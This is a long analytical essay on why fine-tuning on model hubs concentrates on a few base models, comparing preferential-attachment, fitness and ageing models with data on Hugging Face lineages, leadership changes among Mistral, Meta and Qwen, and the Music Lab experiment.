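The red draws contribute the factors 1, 2, …, j to the numerator and the black draws contribute 1, 2, …, n − j. The denominators are 2, 3, …, n + 1, because the urn gains one ball at a time. Every order of the draws has the same probability, and multiplying it by the number of possible orders, n!/(j!(n − j)!), gives 1/(n + 1).

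Every split is therefore equally likely, from all black to all red. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* describes the value at which the red share settles in the long run as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In 20 percent of runs, one family ends up with more than 90 percent of the total, even though the two roots were identical. If developers instead chose between the families by tossing a fair coin, both shares would approach one half.

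The shares settle because each draw changes them less than the one before. If a share x of the N balls is red, the expected share after any number of further draws is still x. The standard deviation of its eventual value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{N+1}}$$

A family that leads by seven models to three will finish at 70 percent, give or take 14 percentage points, so its rival could still catch up. At 7,000 to 3,000, the margin is half a point. The leader's share stays near 70 percent in the second case because it happened to be there when the shares stopped moving much, not because 70 percent is a natural outcome.

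A more general theorem in *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) allows any starting numbers w and b, with Δ balls added per draw. The final share then follows a beta distribution with parameters w/Δ and b/Δ. If both colours start with 50 balls and each draw adds one, the final share is usually close to one half, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Luck therefore matters much less when two roots both start with many users. But if each colour starts with one ball and each draw adds ten, one colour ends above 90 percent in about 81 percent of runs. Bulk uploads could have that effect, since one developer's choice would add many derivatives to a family at once.

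The urn leaves out new roots, which slowly erode every established share in Simon's process. The first root's share falls in proportion to n^(−r), so with r = 0.09, a tenfold increase in the number of models reduces it by 19 percent. Under Price's rule with a = 1, the same growth reduces an old parent's share of direct derivatives by about 68 percent, so individual parents can lose share much faster than the families they belong to.

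### When attraction isn't proportional to popularity

So far, we have assumed that a model with ten times as many links is about ten times as likely to become the next new model's parent. Krapivsky and colleagues relax this assumption by making the probability proportional to k^γ, where k counts a model's children plus its link to its own parent. A model with 1,000 links is then 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with ten links if γ = 1, ten times as likely if γ = 0.5, and 1,000 times as likely if γ = 1.5.

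If γ is below 1, the number of models with k links follows a stretched exponential, which falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. If γ is above 1, one model eventually gets nearly all the links. For γ between 1 and 2, other models keep attracting a small and shrinking share, a result that also appears in *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection* (2023).

Above γ = 2, there is even a chance that every newcomer, forever, adapts the first model. When the first model has N links and N others have one each, the next newcomer chooses it with probability N^γ/(N + N^γ). The chance that this never fails is

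$$\prod_{N=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+N^{1-\gamma}}$$

This is zero for γ up to 2 and about 27 percent for γ = 3.

A power law therefore requires attraction proportional to popularity, at least for large k. Krapivsky and colleagues note that for γ between roughly 0.8 and 1, the distribution changes little for models with up to 1,000 links. Few models on a hub have more than that, so in practice slightly weaker attraction could be hard to distinguish from proportional attraction. Attraction well above proportional should be easier to rule out, because most new links would go to one parent and its share would grow over time.

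### Fitness and late arrivals

None of these processes allows for a better model. Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási added quality of a sort in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*. They gave each item a fixed fitness η and made its chance of attracting a link proportional to ηk. An item that joined at time t₀ then grows as

$$k(t) \propto \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{\eta/C}$$

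where the constant C depends on how fitness varies across all items. If fitness is uniform between 0 and 1, C is 1.255.

In this case, a model with fitness 0.5 that arrives as number 1,000 grows with exponent 0.40, and a model with fitness 1 that arrives as number 10,000 grows with exponent 0.80. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the newer model catches up when the hub reaches 100,000 models, then moves ahead. If the two had equal fitness, the newer model would always stay behind on average.

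The overall distribution still looks much like a power law, with an exponent of 2.255 and a small logarithmic correction, so we can tell little from its shape about whether the leaders were early or good. Fitness differences may even be enough to produce a skewed distribution without any effect of popularity. *Science of science* (2022) points out that citation counts can be skewed simply because papers differ in their underlying rates of citation.

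In a companion paper, *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási identify three regimes. When all items are equally fit, the earliest items lead, but their share of all links tends to zero as the network grows. When fitness varies, the fittest items overtake the earliest, though the share held by the fittest usually shrinks too. In the third regime, which physicists call condensation, the fittest item keeps a fixed share however many competitors arrive.

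Condensation occurs when items close to the maximum fitness are rare enough. Suppose the density of fitness values η is proportional to (1 − η)^λ, so that a larger λ means fewer items near the top. Condensation starts when λ exceeds 1, and in Bianconi and Barabási's calculation the condensed share of incoming links is 1 − 1/λ, or half at λ = 2. Intuitively, an excellent item has few close competitors, and newcomers seldom match it.

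Bianconi and Barabási assign that share to one winner. *Effects of Fitness on Generative Graph Models with Preferential Attachment* (Van Velzen, 2022) describes a weaker effect, in which items with very high fitness receive an outsized share of links. The difference matters for model families because several excellent models from competing developers would be much less of a monoculture than a single winner.

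### Ageing

Old language models become less attractive as better ones appear, however popular they are. Dorogovtsev and Mendes modeled this kind of decline in *Evolution of reference networks with aging*, making the chance of a new link proportional to k·τ^(−α), where k is the number of links an item already has and τ is its age. At α = 1, an item twelve times as old as another needs twelve times as many links to be equally attractive.

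Weak ageing raises the power-law exponent in their process only slightly, from 3 without ageing to about 3.12 at α = 0.1. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches infinity, so very popular items become rarer. When α exceeds 1, the power law disappears and the tail becomes exponential. New items then link mostly to recent ones, so the network comes to resemble a chain.

Families respond differently, because if no new roots arrived, every model in a chain would descend from the first one, even if nobody had adapted that model directly for years. New roots break the chain, and with r = 0.09, only about 9 percent of models have a lineage that runs back 25 steps or more before reaching a root. Under uniform choice, the average model would be only about 13 steps from the first one if there were no new roots, so the first root keeps a large share. In a chain, this distance keeps growing, so old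 families eventually stop gaining members.

Fitness can restore the heavy tail that ageing removes. Garavaglia, van der Hofstad and Woeginger (2017), in *The dynamics of power laws*, consider ageing strong enough that each item attracts only a finite number of links in its lifetime. If fitness has an upper limit, the tail is exponential. If fitness has no limit and very high values are exponentially rare, the power law can return. Making attraction grow faster than the number of links cannot restore the power law, because the number of items in their process would then become infinite in a finite time.

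### Popularity, fitness and ageing together

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, combined all three effects in a formula for the citations a paper has received t years after publication:

$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} - 1\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of its lifetime attention that the paper has already received. μ determines when the attention comes, and σ determines how spread out it is. λ is relative fitness, and m is a constant. Wang and colleagues set m to 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) applies the formula to fine-tuned models and sets m to 1.

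The exponential comes from popularity. At each moment, new links arrive at a rate proportional to λ(c + m) times the rate at which attention is passing. The logarithm of c + m therefore rises by λ over the item's lifetime. It starts at ln m, so the final count is

$$c(\infty) = m(e^{\lambda} - 1)$$

With m = 1, a base model with fitness λ = 4 ends with 54 fine-tunes and one with λ = 8 ends with 2,980, a 56-fold difference. Without feedback from popularity, only the constant m would attract links, and the totals would be 4 and 8, a twofold difference.

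The final count depends only on λ and m, so being early brings no lasting advantage in itself. Early counts can also be misleading. When the λ = 8 model has received half of its lifetime attention, it has 54 fine-tunes, the same number the λ = 4 model ends with. If the λ = 4 model ages quickly, both could have 54 fine-tunes on the same day, even though the λ = 8 model will gain another 2,900 and the λ = 4 model will gain none.

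The formula does not imply a power law by itself, because the shape of the tail depends on how fitness, λ, varies across models, which the formula takes as given. If λ follows a bell curve, the final counts are approximately lognormal at the top. If high values of λ are exponentially rare, the counts follow a power law.

Wang and colleagues define fitness, λ, as the community's response to a paper and estimate it from the paper's citation history, so it doesn't measure quality directly. A model from a famous company could have high fitness because of publicity, good documentation or a permissive licence. The formula also has three adjustable numbers per item and can match many different curves, so a close fit to past data is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Using five years of citations, Wang and colleagues correctly forecast the later citation range for 93.5 percent of physics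 papers from the 1960s.

The formula has two other weaknesses that matter for AI models. It doesn't allow for a sudden revival, such as renewed interest after an outside discovery. It also assumes that attraction is proportional to popularity, but *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (2018) reports that the citation networks used to validate the formula deviate from this.

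### The predictions compared

The versions disagree most about latecomers, which makes the fate of late releases a more useful test than the shape of the tail.

| Growth rule | Tail | First movers | Latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice among all models | Thin for children; power law for families, exponent 1 + 1/(1 − r) | Small lead in children, large lead in family size | Few children; about half of new roots never get any |
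| Uniform choice among roots only | Thin for both children and families | Small lead | Smaller families, but no giants to compete with |
| Price's rule | Power law for children, exponent 2 + a | Lead on average, with a shrinking share | Almost no chance of many children |
| Pólya urn with no new entrants | Any split possible | Early chance fixes the shares | None arrive |
| Weaker than proportional attraction | Stretched exponential | Smaller lead than under Price's rule | Somewhat better chances |
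| Stronger than proportional attraction | One giant and many tiny counts | One early model takes nearly all links | Almost nothing |
| Popularity and fitness | Near power law, exponent 2.255 if fitness is uniform; a lasting giant is possible | Lead until fitter models overtake | Can win if fit enough |
| Popularity and ageing | Steeper power law if α is below 1, exponential if above | Lead fades as α rises | Recent models attract more of the new links |
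| Popularity, fitness and ageing | Depends on how fitness varies | No lasting advantage from being early | Final count depends on relative fitness |

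## Does the record of fine-tuning fit the prediction?

The record partly fits preferential attachment. A small number of parent models have most of the children, as the theory predicts. But the leading developer changed twice between late 2023 and early 2026, which the simplest versions of the theory make almost impossible. Most of the evidence is snapshots and totals, which cannot show whether popularity itself attracts developers. A more direct test exists, but nobody appears to have published its results for a model hub.

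### The largest component is not a family

Wei and colleagues built a network of 685,139 models joined by 682,785 parent-child links. It has 29,362 components, which are groups of models connected by chains of links, regardless of direction. The largest contains 299,490 models, or 43.7 percent of the network. They take this component as a sign that much of the open-model world has evolved around a few "backbone" models.

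The component with 44 percent of all models contains several families. It includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, which three different companies trained separately. Merging connects them, because a merged model has several parents and puts all of their families in the same component.

The averaging methods described earlier need models of the same shape, so they could not combine BERT with Qwen. But the "merge" category also includes models built by connecting different parts. Wei and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose parents include Google's image model SigLIP 2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That release puts every relative of SigLIP 2 in the same component as every relative of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But a flaw in Qwen's weights couldn't reach SigLIP 2's other derivatives.

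A small number of such connections created the giant component. The fine-tunes, adapters, quantizations and merges add up to 653,042, which leaves 32,097 models without a parent. If every derivative had exactly one parent, there would be 32,097 components, one for each family. There are 2,735 fewer, so merges joined separate groups only 2,735 times, and the largest component contains at most 2,736 families.

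This calculation uses fewer roots than the 61,386 "base models" that Wei and colleagues list. Their figure seems to include every model with children, even those that also have a parent. The 32,097 roots and the 29,286 derivatives with children of their own add up to 61,383, three fewer than the published number. If so, roots make up 4.7 percent of the network, not the 9 percent used in the earlier calculations. The exponent that Simon's process predicts for family sizes then falls from 2.10 to 2.05, and the first root's expected share of all models rises from 31 to 54 percent.

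*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) suggests that nearly all models could end up in a single component if merging becomes more popular. That could happen without any base model gaining a larger share of descendants, so the component's size is a poor measure of concentration.

### Few models have any children

Developers do not choose parents uniformly at random. If they did, almost half of all models in the network would have at least one child, but only about 9 percent do, and only 4.5 percent of derivatives do. Huge families alone would not show this, because Simon's process can produce them even under uniform choice.

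A second dataset supports the same conclusion. Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million models in 2025 and found 191,072 fine-tuning links and 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes with the same parent. The average fine-tune therefore had about 1,254 siblings, compared with about two under uniform choice. Bulk uploads inflate the observed average, but they would have to account for nearly all of it for uniform choice to fit the data.

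The same counts give an HHI of 0.0066 for direct parents, equivalent to 152 equally popular models. About 21 percent of the fine-tunes started from another fine-tune, and some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations.

Price's rule fits the record better if we adjust its constant, a. With a = 1, a third of models would have children, still far too many. Setting a to about 0.11 matches the observed 9 percent. At that value, a model's first child makes it ten times as likely to attract another, because its weight rises from 0.11 to 1.11.

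This adjusted rule also comes close to a figure from Bhandari and colleagues, who found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26 percent, had 80 percent of all fine-tunes. With a = 0.11, the top 1.26 percent of models would have more than 75 percent of the children, compared with about 29 percent with a = 1. The comparison is loose because the two datasets cover different models, but one adjustable number roughly accounts for both datasets.

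Large differences in how well models suit further fine-tuning could also produce this pattern, even if no developer looked at download counts. Most uploads are adapters and compressed copies that their makers never meant as starting points for others, while a few are well-documented releases from large companies.

### The disruption index

Wei and colleagues also asked whether a new derivative draws later developers away from its parent. They adapted an index from research on scientific papers, where a "disruptive" paper is one that later authors cite without citing its predecessors. For each model, they looked at the derivatives that appeared in the following 90 days and calculated

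$$\text{MDI} = \frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z}$$

Here X is the number built on the new model but not its parent, Y is the number built on both, and Z is the number built on the parent but not the new model. If three developers use only the new model, two use only its parent, and one merges both models, the index is (3 − 2)/6, or 0.17.

The index averaged −0.53 across 29,286 models, with a large peak near −1. If there are no merges, an index of −0.53 means the parent gained a little over three times as many derivatives as the new model. Scores were lowest for adapters and highest for fine-tunes. They tended to fall when Wei and colleagues lengthened the window to 180 days, so parents generally kept attracting developers for longer than the new models did.

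These averages understate the parents' advantage because the calculation leaves out every derivative that never had a child, which is more than 95 percent of them. But a low score may be weak evidence about the new model itself. A fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that attracts 20 derivatives in 90 days is unusually successful, but its index is −0.92 if its parent attracts 500 in the same period.

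Wei and colleagues interpret the result as strong path dependence, meaning that early events determine later ones, but the index doesn't establish that. Developers might return to the parent because others have used it, or because a general-purpose model from a large company is a better starting point than one fine-tuned for medical billing.

### An exponent below 2

Wei and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of children per model, using models with at least five children, and got an exponent of 1.92. Price's rule cannot produce an exponent this low in a large network, because its exponent is 2 + a and a is positive. With a = 0.11, the exponent is 2.11. The predicted curve is slightly shallower at small counts, so a fit starting at five children would give roughly 2.03, which is still above 1.92.

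The exponent could fall below 2 if the number of parents per model grew, as explained earlier. But merges are rare, and the average derivative in the network has only 1.05 parents.

Nor can 1.92 describe the whole tail. A power law with this exponent has an infinite average, whereas the average model in the network has one child. To see roughly where the law must fail, suppose it held all the way down to one child. About 16 percent of the 61,386 parents, or 9,600 models, would then have five or more children. The number with more than K children would be

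$$9{,}600 \times \left(\frac{K}{5}\right)^{-0.92}$$

which falls to one when K is about 107,000. The most popular parent should therefore have around 107,000 children. Laufer and colleagues found that the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most children of any model in 2025, and all 17 of Black Forest Labs' parent models together had only 38,823 derivatives in 2026. So very large counts seem to be rarer than the fitted law implies.

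The exponent is best understood as the average slope over part of the curve. A curve that steepens steadily, such as a lognormal, can have an average slope of 1.92 over that range and be steeper further out.

### How to test for a power law

Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out the standard procedure in a 2009 paper, *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*. The researcher first picks a minimum value, x_min, and estimates the exponent from the n items at or above it:

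$$\hat{\alpha} \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

The next step is to find D, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves, for every possible x_min, and to choose the x_min with the smallest D. Wei and colleagues report x_min = 5 and D = 0.0198, so the two curves never differ by more than about two percentage points.

Whether that gap is small depends on n, the number of models in the tail. The researcher generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits each one in the same way, and counts how often chance produces a larger gap. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this happens in fewer than 10 percent of the datasets. With 1,000 models in the tail, a gap of 0.0198 would be unremarkable. With 9,600, chance would usually produce a gap of less than 0.01, so the test would probably reject a strict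 power law.

Even if the power law passes this test, another distribution might fit better, so the last step compares it with a lognormal fitted to the same tail. For each model, the researcher calculates the log probability of the observed count under each distribution, subtracts the lognormal's value from the power law's, and then adds up these differences. A positive total favours the power law, and a negative total favours the lognormal. If the total is small compared with its expected random variation, the data can't show which distribution fits better.

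Wei and colleagues report no such comparison, and their phrase "broadly consistent with a power-law distribution" means only that the data resemble one. Such comparisons often count against power laws. Anna Broido and Clauset applied these methods to nearly 1,000 networks in *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019) and found that a lognormal fitted most of them at least as well.

Even if a lognormal clearly fit better, that would not rule out preferential attachment. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) argues that the mechanism can combine with growth to produce lognormal counts. It uses data on citations among physics papers, which gain new citations at a rate almost proportional to the number they already have, especially below 150. The shape of the tail is therefore weak evidence for or against the mechanism.

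### Fitting the citation formula

Bhandari and colleagues instead fitted the formula that Wang and colleagues developed for scientific papers to each base model's monthly count of fine-tunes. They conclude that it fits most models well, with a minority of exceptions.

Bhandari and colleagues' results for the 50 most fine-tuned models are less encouraging. The fitting procedure failed for ten of them, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and six versions of Llama. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to irregular growth, though all ten were also recent releases with short histories. Another ten have fitness values (λ) above 30,000, which imply impossibly large totals because the formula predicts that a model will eventually have about e^λ fine-tunes.

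That leaves 30 models, and the fitness values of 19 imply more than a million eventual fine-tunes each. The fit for Qwen1.5-0.5B implies 1.7 billion. Putting its three published parameters into the published formula gives about 6 million fine-tunes after one year, more than twice the number of models of all kinds on the hub in February 2026. Either the parameters follow a convention that differs from the printed formula, or they cannot serve as estimates of fitness.

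One of the forecasts has also failed. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) put its total at 24.8 million in May 2026, about 16 months after its release. The forecast covered downloads rather than fine-tunes, but used the same formula.

Better fits would still not test preferential attachment, because the formula assumes it. Suppose interest in a model rises after its launch and fades when something better appears, regardless of how many people have already used it. The cumulative count would climb and then flatten, and the formula is flexible enough to fit that curve closely. Laufer and colleagues found this kind of S-shaped growth in the ten largest families on the hub.

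The S-curves do count against preferential attachment without ageing. Under Price's rule, an early leader gains children more slowly than the hub as a whole, but it keeps gaining them as long as the hub grows. A family that levels off while the hub is still growing must have become less attractive, whatever first made it popular.

### Changes of leader

The strongest evidence against a lasting first-mover advantage is Lambert and Brand's monthly count of new derivatives for each prominent model they track. The count excludes copies repackaged for personal computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads.

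The French company Mistral AI led at first, with 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023. Europe's share, nearly all of it Mistral's, peaked at 58 percent in January 2024 and had fallen to 4 percent by February 2026. Meta's share rose from 25 percent in November 2023 to 44 percent in August 2024, soon after Meta released Llama 3.1, then fell to 11 percent. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026.

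If base models attracted new derivatives in proportion to the number they already had, a developer's share of new derivatives would on average equal its share of existing ones. Suppose there were 10,000 derivatives in January 2024 and Qwen had 1 percent of them. The Pólya urn would then predict a final share of 1 percent, give or take 0.1 percentage points. A rise to 69 percent of new derivatives is far larger than chance could produce.

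The adjusted version of Price's rule fits the record even less well. With a = 0.11, a model that arrived when the network had a tenth of its present size would have about 0.8 children on average, and less than one chance in a million of reaching 100. The low value of a that matches the extreme concentration also makes it nearly impossible for latecomers to succeed, so no single value can account for both the small number of parents and the rise of Qwen.

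Some of the monthly figures are unreliable. Lambert and Brand attribute the June 2024 figure, which first put Qwen in the lead, mostly to spam that got through their filter. They date Qwen's real rise from the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. The overall pattern doesn't depend on one month, and downloads followed the same sequence of European, American and Chinese leads.

New entrants can also succeed quickly. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with the tenth-highest total among models of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19 times this benchmark after a week and 20 times after 180 days. But early downloads did not always predict later ones. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 times the benchmark after a week to 0.8 after 90 days, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6.

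Leadership has changed even faster among hosted models. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. The data include only each month's ten most-used models, so "zero" may mean only that Meta's models dropped out of the top ten. Xiaomi's share rose from zero to 27.2 percent within about a month of releasing a model in December 2025.

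Popularity still seems to give established developers some protection. Meta and Google each kept about 10 percent of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026 despite releasing few models. Qwen's success also came from a series of releases, including Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Qwen's reputation and the tools built for its earlier models may have carried over, even though each new base model started with no derivatives. Preferential attachment could therefore be stronger among developers than among individual checkpoints, and a developer can keep its lead while the most used checkpoint changes.

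Longpre and colleagues describe the longer history of downloads as a cycle in which a technical advance spreads activity among many developers, and use then consolidates around the leaders of the next wave. The one-year limit in their main measure exaggerates turnover among individual models, but it doesn't force turnover among developers, since Google or Meta could have kept their lead by releasing new models.

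Figures from later in 2026 suggest that Qwen has kept its lead, but they are totals rather than monthly shares. According to Fortune, Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to mid-August, while in 2026 Google had 418 million and Meta had 227 million. Interconnects predicted early in the year that overtaking Qwen in 2026 would be impossible, and so far nobody has.

### Measuring attachment directly

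*Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) points out that a single snapshot of a network cannot verify preferential attachment. A direct test must record which items gain new links and how many links they already had.

Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, proposed a way to do this. *Emergence of Global Preferential Attachment From Local Interaction* (2009) sets out the steps, which would carry over to a model hub as follows:

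1. Choose a date and count the children of every model that exists at that point. Let N(k) be the number of models with k children.
2. Follow those models for a short period, such as a month. Let A(k) be the number of new children that go to models that started with k.
3. Calculate A(k)/N(k), the average number of new children for a model with k existing ones.

If popularity makes no difference, this average is the same for every k. If attraction is proportional to popularity, a model with 100 children gains about ten times as many new children as a model with ten. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the points fall along a line whose slope estimates γ, the exponent that separates weak, proportional and runaway attachment. The period must be short so that the counts from the first step stay roughly accurate.

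Jeong and colleagues applied the method to scientific citations, the Internet, co-starring film actors and co-authoring scientists. In all four networks, items with more links gained new ones faster. *Clustering and preferential attachment in growing networks* uses a similar measure for scientific collaborations, dividing the observed rate of new links by the rate expected if links formed at random. Without preferential attachment, this ratio would be 1 regardless of how many links a scientist already had, but it clearly rose with the number of links. Exact proportionality is less common. *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* cites measured exponents between 0.8 and 1.0, and a collaboration network where attachment was proportional to the number of links only up to about 500.

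No one appears to have published a study applying these methods to a model hub. The necessary data exist, because Hugging Face has recorded each model's creation date since March 2022. A careful study would have to count a bulk upload as one decision, not thousands. It would also have to repeat the test for individual models, families and developers, because the answer could differ.

A positive result would still be ambiguous. Suppose that half of all base models are good and gain ten fine-tunes a month, the other half are mediocre and gain one, and developers ignore popularity. After a year, the good models have 120 fine-tunes and the mediocre ones have 12. Models with ten times as many fine-tunes are then gaining new ones ten times as fast, the same pattern that proportional attachment would produce.

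To separate the two explanations, researchers need to follow each model over time. After allowing for age, a model's rate of new children should rise with the number it already has if popularity matters, but should not depend on that number if only quality matters. Thong Pham, Paul Sheridan and Hidetoshi Shimodaira developed PAFit, a statistical method that can estimate the effect of popularity and each item's fitness together. It needs enough items whose counts change substantially during the study, which a hub with hundreds of new derivatives a day could provide.

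Even this method can mistake an outside event for the effect of popularity. If a popular training program adds support for a model, the model's number of fine-tunes and its rate of new ones will rise together, though the program may be responsible for both. manlius, who writes a newsletter on complex systems, makes a similar point about maps of model ancestry, warning that a network pattern is probably not enough to identify its cause.

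## What else could cause the concentration, and is it inevitable?

Even if developers ignored popularity, several other causes could concentrate fine-tuning on a few base models, and most of these causes probably contribute. Some concentration is close to inevitable as long as pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning. But a different model could have become the leader, and any leader could be overtaken.

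### Rival causes and their predictions

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Few organisations can pay for pretraining | A short list of ancestors, in no particular order |
| Some models are better | The lead changes after a better model appears |
| Some families cover more sizes or have freer licences | A developer can lead overall without having the top model at every size |
| Tools and tutorials favour certain models | Leaders keep an advantage even if nobody sees download counts |
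| Hub rankings steer attention | A new sort order changes which models people adapt |
| Researchers need comparable baselines | Papers keep using an old model after better ones appear |

The cost of pretraining makes some concentration unavoidable because it limits the number of suppliers. Lambert and Brand name 24 organisations when they sort the developers of prominent open language models by region. If each had an equal share of new derivatives, the HHI would be 1/24, or about 0.04. In February 2026, Qwen's 69 percent share alone contributed 0.48. So cost can explain why there are dozens of suppliers rather than thousands, but not why one of them has most of the derivatives. The richest developer hasn't always led, either. Mistral AI was less than a year old when it led Meta and Google in late 2023.

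Quality explains more of the concentration. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who can use any open model tend to pick the best one. The timing is consistent with this. Chinese open models passed American ones in December 2024 in Arena, a ranking based on blind comparisons by human raters, and passed them in cumulative downloads about eight months later. But DeepSeek V3 took the lead in the ratings, while most of the new derivatives were based on Qwen. DeepSeek V3 is far too large for a hobbyist to fine-tune. Developers seem to have wanted the best model they could afford to fine-tune rather than the top-ranked one.

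That gives an advantage to a developer with models of many sizes, and Qwen's overall lead owes a lot to its range. Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of May 2026. Qwen's own releases take 27 of the 70 places, with at least one in every class. But among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which account for a third of all the downloads they track, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was still first, with 152.4 million downloads against 133.8 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Among models with over 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek had 47 percent of downloads.

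The effect of licences is harder to judge. According to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Alibaba has released more than 460 models under permissive licences. Lambert and Brand credit the success of Llama 3 partly to its licence. However, Mistral lost its lead to Meta even though Mistral 7B had the freer licence, since Meta required very large companies to ask for permission. A permissive licence is evidently not enough to keep a lead, though a restrictive one may rule a model out for some developers.

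The need for baselines probably matters most in research, where an author who fine-tunes the same model as earlier papers can compare results directly. HHI is higher in scientific papers than on the hub, which is consistent with this, though the two figures cover different kinds of model. Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers choose a model because earlier papers used it.

### Signal and improvement

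The remaining causes depend on popularity itself, which can attract developers in two quite different ways.

Popularity can act as a signal of quality. A developer who can't test 50 base models may assume that the one with the most downloads is good. This is pure imitation, since the downloads don't change the model, but it may be a sensible shortcut.

Popularity can also improve the product, because a widely used model accumulates tutorials, bug fixes and software support. The next developer gets better results from that model even without knowing that it is popular. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes a similar cycle, in which derivatives draw in new users who make more derivatives. Rai also notes that Alibaba sells access to Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa. A sales channel can make a model popular without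 either mechanism.

Imitation and improvement both make a model's rate of new derivatives rise with the number it already has, so the direct test for preferential attachment can't tell them apart. Hiding the download counts could, because imitation would weaken at once while the tutorials and bug fixes would still be there. Qwen's lead has lasted through several releases. This is some evidence for improvement, because tools can carry over to a new model and download counts don't, but a good reputation also carries over.

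Survey data suggest that practical difficulties matter to developers at least as much as raw performance. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 23 percent of 1,411 developers named deployment complexity as a challenge with open models, and 18 percent named difficulty with fine-tuning. Only 17 percent said performance wasn't good enough. Eighteen percent had trouble evaluating or comparing models, which is when copying other people makes most sense. The survey wasn't about why developers choose one open model over another, so it supports both mechanisms only indirectly.

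### The Music Lab experiment

The cleanest evidence that visible popularity changes outcomes comes from an experiment with pop music. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website popular with teenagers and young adults.

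The site put a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds". People in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, but not the counts from the other seven. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. Salganik and colleagues could therefore watch the same market develop eight times, which nobody can do with Hugging Face.

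They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most-downloaded song at the top.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The hits also differed from world to world. An average song got only about 17 downloads per world in the first run, so some differences were bound to arise by chance. To allow for that, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves of about 700 people and compared them. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two halves, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.01 in the first run and p < 0.001 in the second).

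Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the independent group. They found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second run, which suggests that sorting by popularity strengthens the effect. This comparison is less reliable than the one between groups within a run, because the two runs had different participants. Women and girls made up 36 percent of participants in the first run and 74 percent in the second.

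*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants in a similar market, used false counts that turned the popularity ranking upside down. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs climbed back.

### From songs to base models

The experiment resembles a model hub in some ways. The median participant listened to only one song, so popularity probably strongly influenced which songs people tried. A developer choosing among Qwen's 271 parent models won't try many of them either, and hubs let visitors sort models by popularity, much like the column of songs ordered by popularity in the second run.

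Developers can run benchmarks, and they have more to lose from a bad choice than Music Lab's participants, who risked only a few minutes of listening. Both differences should weaken imitation. But developers also choose models repeatedly and read each other's advice, while Music Lab's participants took part once and couldn't discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets for reasons like these. The experiment also excludes any improvement a product gains from being widely used, because a song doesn't get better when other people download it.

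The experiment makes it plausible that rankings help determine which of several comparable base models wins, but it can't show how large the effect is. A hub could measure the effect by showing random groups of visitors different counts or sort orders, but none appears to have published such a test.

### What raises adoption within a family

Some direct evidence comes from Hugging Face, where Liu (2025), in *Fine-Tuning*, analysed 63,767 models in 14,581 families to see what was associated with more downloads. Models fine-tuned from a base with strong signals of quality had more downloads. Variety in the tasks a family's fine-tunes covered, and in its sizes and compressed versions, was also associated with more downloads. But the benefit of variety rose to a peak and then declined, and in large families each model tended to get fewer downloads.

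Liu measured a base model's quality by its likes on the hub and its links to academic work. Likes measure popularity, so the result is equally consistent with developers recognising good models and with developers following the crowd. The finding on variety is more useful here because it agrees with the evidence that Qwen gained from offering models in so many sizes.

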